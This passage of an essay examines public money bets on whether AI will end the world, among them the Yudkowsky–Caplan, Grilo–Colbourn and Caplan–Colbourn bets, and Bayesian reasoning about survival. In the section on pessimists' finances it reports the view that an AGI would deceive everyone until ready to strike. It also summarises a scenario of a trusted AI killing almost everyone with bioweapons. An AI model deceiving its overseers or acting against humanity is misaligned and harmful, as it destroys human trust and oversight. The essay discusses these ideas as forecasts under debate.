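In 2012 Yudkowsky took $100 from a user called MixedNuts and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people are not uploads, and disease, old age, work and natural birth are still around. He would repay twice what he received, as in Caplan's bet, but over a century that is a real interest rate of only 0.7% a year. Almost anybody should accept a loan at that rate, whatever they expect of the future.

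### Grilo's €10,000

By far the largest of these bets began in 2024. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety work, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted a bet that would leave him with more to give. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

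Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or an organisation he chooses €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Unlike Caplan and Yudkowsky, Grilo and Colbourn specified the price index and the months to compare, April 2024 and December 2027.

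Grilo put the term at 3.67 years, and doubling money in that time is a real return of about 21% a year. He compared this with the 5% he expected from global stocks, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000, so the bet would be worth making if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. He expected 90%, or €18,000, and counted the €8,000 gain over his original €10,000 as extra donations. If he would otherwise have left the money in stocks until 2028, the gain is closer to €6,000.

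Colbourn was near his break-even point. He thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would prevent him from ever having to repay, and receiving €10,000 now in exchange for a 50% chance of owing €20,000 has an expected value of zero. He also expected his investments, mostly start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if people survived. If they did, he would profit from borrowing at 21% even if there were no chance of doom.

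Several critics told Colbourn to take out a loan instead. One reckoned that he could borrow €10,000 and pay back about €15,000 after four years, a little under 11% a year, and thought the market for this bet was simply the market for four-year personal loans. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him, whatever his assets, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might go above 15%, and he might lose the pledged coins. Another suggestion was to sell half of his investments and buy them back with borrowed money. He objected that a 50% fall in the market could then wipe him out.

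The critics were right about the price. Even at 15% a year, a €10,000 loan would cost about €16,700 at the end of the term, while the bet costs €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn chose the bet mainly because he thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, and because he wanted people to see how serious he was. A loan would also have funded the donation, but it would have drawn less attention.

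Colbourn was willing to bet much more. For nearly a year he had offered on X to take up to $250,000 and pay back double after five years, and had found one taker, for about $30. He offered his house in Manchester as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce the contract. Sumner's objection might also hold in court, since another adviser warned that the deal might legally be a home loan at around 14% interest, which some lending laws could treat as usury.

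### Caplan's second bet

Colbourn also tried to interest Caplan in a bet in 2024, without success, but they agreed on one two years later. Caplan (2026) announced it in *Bet On It* on 21 April, spelling his opponent's name "Colburn". He had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

The table compares the four bets in which the pessimist repays double. The last column shows the probability that a pessimist who discounts the future at 2% a year must assign to never having to repay.

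| Pessimist and optimist | Start | Years | Real cost per year | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and MixedNuts | 2012 | 100 | 0.7% | None needed |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan | 2017 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Colbourn and Grilo | 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |
| Colbourn and Caplan | 2026 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |

Caplan called the new bet "a much better deal for me than the original", since he now doubles his money in less than four years. He added that pessimists should also like it better, because AI has advanced so fast that his defeat should look more likely in 2026 than it did in 2017.

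That is true only if their fears have grown enough to cover the higher price. A 35% chance of doom spread evenly over 13 years is a little over 3% a year, while 46% over less than four years is about 15% a year. In 2017 a reader, Mark Bahner, advised Yudkowsky to wait until much closer to the apocalypse before making such a bet, but when the deadline and repayment are fixed, waiting makes the pessimist's loan far more expensive.

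The short term makes Colbourn's acceptance more informative than Yudkowsky's, because impatience explains less of it. Even at a discount rate of 4%, Colbourn would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 at about 42%, whereas Yudkowsky would have needed only 17%. But this holds only if Colbourn had no cheaper way to borrow $250 and wanted only money from the bet. Caplan also has to trust Colbourn to pay. He will have some evidence about that before 2030, because Colbourn's much larger debt to Grilo falls due two years earlier.

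## What the bet can and cannot prove

Neither Caplan nor Yudkowsky stood to gain much money from the bet. Caplan bets in public because he thinks it shows who believes what they say and whose judgment deserves trust.

### Betting as a test of sincerity

Caplan argued on Econlib (2017) that ranking people who make public predictions by accuracy is vital because nobody has time to follow more than a few of them. He recommends the "Bettors' Oath", a promise to bet on any public statement or retract it. He would start by ignoring commentators who refuse to bet, whom he compares to self-proclaimed tennis champions who have never played a match in public.

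Still, bets make people more precise. One commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* offers to bet $10 against people's $100 when they call something certain, and usually finds that by "a sure thing" they meant something like 70%. The doom bet likewise put a date on a vague dispute, though Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat it as his considered forecast.

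But $100 is a weak test of sincerity. Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's (2017) post announcing the bet, mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the weightiest matters with a sum that is trivial next to 13 years' income. If Yudkowsky loses, the bet will have cost him $100 in 2017 money, or less than $8 a year. Another of Gelman's commenters suspected that many people who bet against Caplan don't believe the odds are good but are willing to lose a little money to make a statement.

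People who disagree about AI can bet much more than Caplan and Yudkowsky did. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against them. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side should expect a profit only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Two of its members have $25,000 each at risk, so they probably believe the chance is that high.

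Peter, a reader of Econlib (2020), wanted people to bet 10% of a year's income and thought anyone who refused was insincere. Another reader, Ron, pointed out that those who refused might just dislike risk. A pessimist may also be unable to bet that much on extinction even if he wants to, as Colbourn found. A small stake may therefore show only that optimists don't trust pessimists to repay them.

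Publicity makes a bet even harder to interpret. Sumner thought the doom bet was fine if its purpose was to put two prominent intellectuals on record, but people who bet in public also stake their reputations. One Bet On It reader would turn down slightly favourable odds on an outcome with a 20% chance, because they would probably have to concede in public and the money wouldn't make up for it. The same reader thought Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost a famous bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon, would happily have accepted an expected loss of $10,000 for a 10% chance of beating Simon. If pride can lead people to refuse good bets or accept bad ones, we can't infer their beliefs from the odds.

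Yudkowsky also wants to lose. A reader called blink thought that this alone made it impossible to infer his beliefs from the bet.

Optimists can fail Caplan's test too. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that he declined because competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. His refusal doesn't show that he secretly expects AI to kill him, and a pessimist's refusal to bet shouldn't be taken as a sign of insincerity either.

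### Caplan's winning streak

Yudkowsky was joking about exploiting Caplan's betting record, but he took the record seriously. In June 2017, when other Econlib readers were criticizing it, he told them to beware of "being too smart to see the bloody obvious". He wrote that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something important.

By then Caplan had won 14 bets out of 14. He reached 20 out of 20 on 1 January 2020 and 21 that August, and Gelman's post gives his record as 23 out of 23. He still had not lost in March 2024, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his open bets. He accepts that anyone can win one bet by luck, but compares a long record to a tennis ranking, which takes skill. After his 21st win, Caplan (2020) called a consistent record "almost all signal".

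The chance of winning 20 coin tosses in a row is less than one in a million, but many of Caplan's bets were much safer than a coin toss. Sumner went through Caplan's list in January 2020 and guessed that he himself would have won about 16 of the 20, though he still found a perfect score extraordinary. Someone with an 80% chance of winning each bet would win all 20 about 1% of the time, and someone with a 95% chance would do so about 36% of the time. The streak is strong evidence that Caplan's bets were good ones, but he could have achieved it by forecasting unusually well or by finding people who accept bad odds.

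Gelman credits much of Caplan's betting record to his choice of bets. He calls 23 out of 23 a great record, but notes that Caplan offered 1-to-100 odds on the first bet, so his win was no surprise, and that he got lucky in a couple of others. People come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he is good at turning these into bets. Richard Hanania, commenting on Sumner's post, added that Caplan picks his opponents. Beating the silliest predictions on the internet is less impressive than beating a market or a consensus of experts.

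In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan explains that he starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction and looks for people who mistake hyperbole for literal truth. He has apparently never said how many bets he turned down, so outsiders can't tell how selective he is.

Gelman also gives more general reasons why probabilities are hard to infer from bets. A bettor may doubt that the other side will pay, or may worry that anyone willing to bet knows something he doesn't. Some people bet to make a point or for fun, and the public hears about only some bets. The doom bet has most of these problems.

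Caplan's wins also cover many subjects, including elections, unemployment and petrol prices. One Econlib reader thought 14 wins on one subject would be much more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects, because expertise in one field may not carry over to another. Caplan has little record on AI, since his bets with Yudkowsky, Barnett, Karnofsky and Colbourn are all still open.

Caplan's winning streak will probably end within a few years. He is likely to lose his bet with Barnett about AI and his exams by January 2029, and he is almost certain to lose a bet about the climate. In 2014 he staked $333.33 against $1,000 from Yoram Bauman, an economist who performs stand-up comedy. Caplan wins if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is less than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Standup Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) reports that the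 first 11 years averaged 0.33°C above that limit. To win, Caplan needs the last four years to average about 1.25°C colder than those 11. Both this bet and the doom bet run to the end of 2029.

In both of the bets he is losing, Caplan expected the usual pattern to hold, while his opponents had good evidence of a change. One of Caplan's readers recalled that he thought climate scientists were overconfident and that the apparent warming might be statistical noise. When he bet against Barnett, he relied on the base rate for overhyped technologies. Yudkowsky also claims to know why the usual pattern will break. He may be wrong, but Caplan's past wins are weakest as evidence in this kind of dispute, because many of them were against people who had no good reason to expect a change.

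### How wording decided the EU bet

In 2008 Caplan read a claim by the political writer Mark Steyn that the European Union would collapse, and that 2020 was a rather cautious date for it. He offered Steyn $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would "officially withdraw" before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did the economist David Henderson, who had not predicted a collapse but thought the terms were generous.

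When British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016, Steyn declared victory. Caplan (2016) now expected Steyn to win, but would not pay until the British Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain. Several friends advised him to concede, saying everyone knew how it would end. But negotiations took years, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, 30 days too late for Steyn to win. Caplan admitted on Econlib that he "clearly got lucky". He had also spent far too much of the previous two years worrying about his perfect record, which suggests that pride affects even people who bet to think more clearly.

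Caplan and Steyn disagreed about whether the EU was about to collapse. That is hard to judge, so they bet on whether one large country would leave, which is much less than a collapse. Caplan therefore nearly lost even though the EU was not falling apart, and he won only because the bet required an official withdrawal, not just a vote to withdraw. One reader, Kurt Schuler, called the result a draw in spirit, while another thought Caplan had won fairly because the EU still existed.

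Caplan and Yudkowsky's real disagreement is about whether people will lose control of advanced AI, but their bet depends on whether anyone is on the Earth's surface on a particular night. *AI 2027*, a set of scenarios that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, shows how Caplan could win the bet even if Yudkowsky is right about losing control. In one of its endings, as Pinker quotes it, an AI that people had come to trust kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, when Yudkowsky would already have owed Caplan the money for about six months.

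### What pessimists do with their money

Caplan said in 2026 that sincere pessimists would be borrowing heavily, which offers a way to test their sincerity without a bet. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, proposes a similar test using the stock market. Cowen (2026) argues in *Mistakes in financial economics* that people who expect disaster should buy puts, options that gain value when share prices fall. He thinks people's bets against the market, rather than the shares they own, show what they really believe.

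In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen describes one answer that pessimists at a conference in Berkeley had already given him. They said an AGI would deceive everyone until it was ready, so the end would come as a complete surprise. Cowen replied that in that case they must expect that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade even a few investors beforehand. This is an awkward prediction for people who work to persuade others. But Yudkowsky's reply about bond prices applies to share prices too.

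Many pessimists also expect share prices to rise first. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias replied to Cowen that people who worry about AI mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay out if the whole market rises quickly. This fits their expectation that AI will become enormously capable before it becomes deadly. Someone who expected a catastrophe by 2030 and bet against the market could lose everything in a boom, even if the catastrophe came in 2032.

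Caplan's borrowing test works only against someone who is nearly certain of doom and expects it soon. Suppose a pessimist can borrow at 10% a year for four years and thinks there is a 10% chance the world ends before he has to repay. On average the loan costs him about 7% a year instead of 10%, which is a reason to borrow slightly more. If he puts the chance at 90%, he expects to repay about 15 cents for every dollar he borrows, and Caplan is right that he should borrow as much as he can.

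The same reasoning applies to saving. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discussed whether to pay into a pension, and noted that humanity would still have an almost 90% chance of existing in 2030. A LessWrong commenter argued that even someone who gives the universe a 95% chance of vanishing overnight should plan for the other 5%, because plans matter only if the universe survives.

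People's finances are a poor guide to their fears in other cases too. Many people worried about nuclear war during the Cold War without spending their retirement savings, and few would call them hypocrites. Apart from medical costs, even people who learn they have a fatal illness change their spending surprisingly little. Pessimists who want to persuade governments also have a reason to live conventionally, since officials may be less willing to listen to someone who has spent his savings in expectation of the end of the world.

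Some pessimists do behave at least partly as Caplan and Cowen demand. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that because of his views on AI, his family had not paid off its student loans and he bought a car with the longest loan he could get, though he could have paid cash. Soares has put nothing into his retirement account for a decade. Another pessimist took a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on the danger. These choices cost far more than $100 if the world survives, so they are better evidence of sincerity than Yudkowsky's bet, but they are not evidence that the pessimists are right.

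### Bets on protective laws

One proposal from the pessimists' side avoids betting on extinction by having the pessimist bet that governments will act to reduce the danger before 2030. For example, he could bet that the US will temporarily ban new data centres or sign an agreement with China on advanced AI. He expects to live to spend any winnings, and if he loses, he gives up money he didn't expect to have long to enjoy.

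Suppose he gives a ban a 20% chance, and thinks he has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 40% chance without it. Someone who ignored survival would need to win at least $400 to justify risking $100. A pessimist who would otherwise have saved the $100 for later, and who values money only if he is alive to spend it, needs to win only about $178:

0.2 × 0.9 × $178 ≈ 0.8 × 0.4 × $100.

He can therefore offer better odds than other people, and whoever bets against him needs an opinion only about politics.

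The advantage disappears if he would have spent the $100 at once. He then gives up $100 of spending for certain and has only an 18% chance of getting anything back, because the ban must pass and he must survive. He needs to win about $456 to break even, so he should demand longer odds than an ordinary bettor.

Which side to take is even less clear for someone who wants the money to reduce the danger. Extra money may help most if a law narrowly passes or fails, and do little if governments solve the problem or ignore it. Critics also pointed out that a $100 bet on a law offers $100 to anyone who can block it, and ties up money the pessimist could have spent campaigning for it.

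The result would also be weak evidence about doom. Congress might ban new data centres because of the price of electricity, and AI might turn out to be harmless without any law. If enough pessimists bet for the reasons in the proposal, the odds would stop being a good guide to whether the law will pass.

Bets on how AI changes the world are closer to the real dispute. In one, Caplan pays Holden Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. A catastrophe that halved output would probably leave people alive to settle the debt. But Karnofsky would also win if AI stayed under control and made everyone rich, so his winning wouldn't show that the pessimists were right either.

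### Only survivors keep score

If Yudkowsky wins the bet, nobody will be alive to see it. One LessWrong commenter imagined many possible worlds, of which 55% end by 2030. Caplan would gain prestige in the 45% that survive and Yudkowsky would gain it in none, even though most of the worlds had ended. Caplan's betting record has the same problem. In every future where someone is alive to read it, he will be able to add two doom bets to his wins on 1 January 2030, whether the danger was one in a million or nine in ten.

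Survival is still some evidence against the pessimists, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much. Suppose somebody is undecided between two views. On the pessimist's view, AI has a 10% chance of ending the world by 2030. On Caplan's view, the chance is practically zero. If the person gives each view a 50% chance now and the world survives, their confidence in the pessimist's view should become

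(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

If the world survives to 2030, people should become only slightly less confident in the pessimist's view, because both views made survival likely. Someone who starts out 80% confident in the pessimist's view should still be 78% confident afterwards.

The table gives the same calculation for other forecasts, always starting from 50%.

| Chance of doom by 2030 on the pessimist's view | Confidence in that view if the world survives |
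|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 3% | 49% |

The last row is for people who expect most of the danger after 2030. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him while arguing that nobody has convincingly explained how AI would kill everyone. If we take Hubinger's figure as 10% and spread it evenly over the decade, only about 3% falls before the bet's deadline. Hubinger would therefore have almost no reason to change his mind if Caplan collected his $200.

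Survivors can learn something from surviving, even though they could not have observed anything else. As the first row shows, anyone who was 90% sure of doom by 2030 and is still alive on New Year's Day that year should suspect that they badly misjudged the danger.
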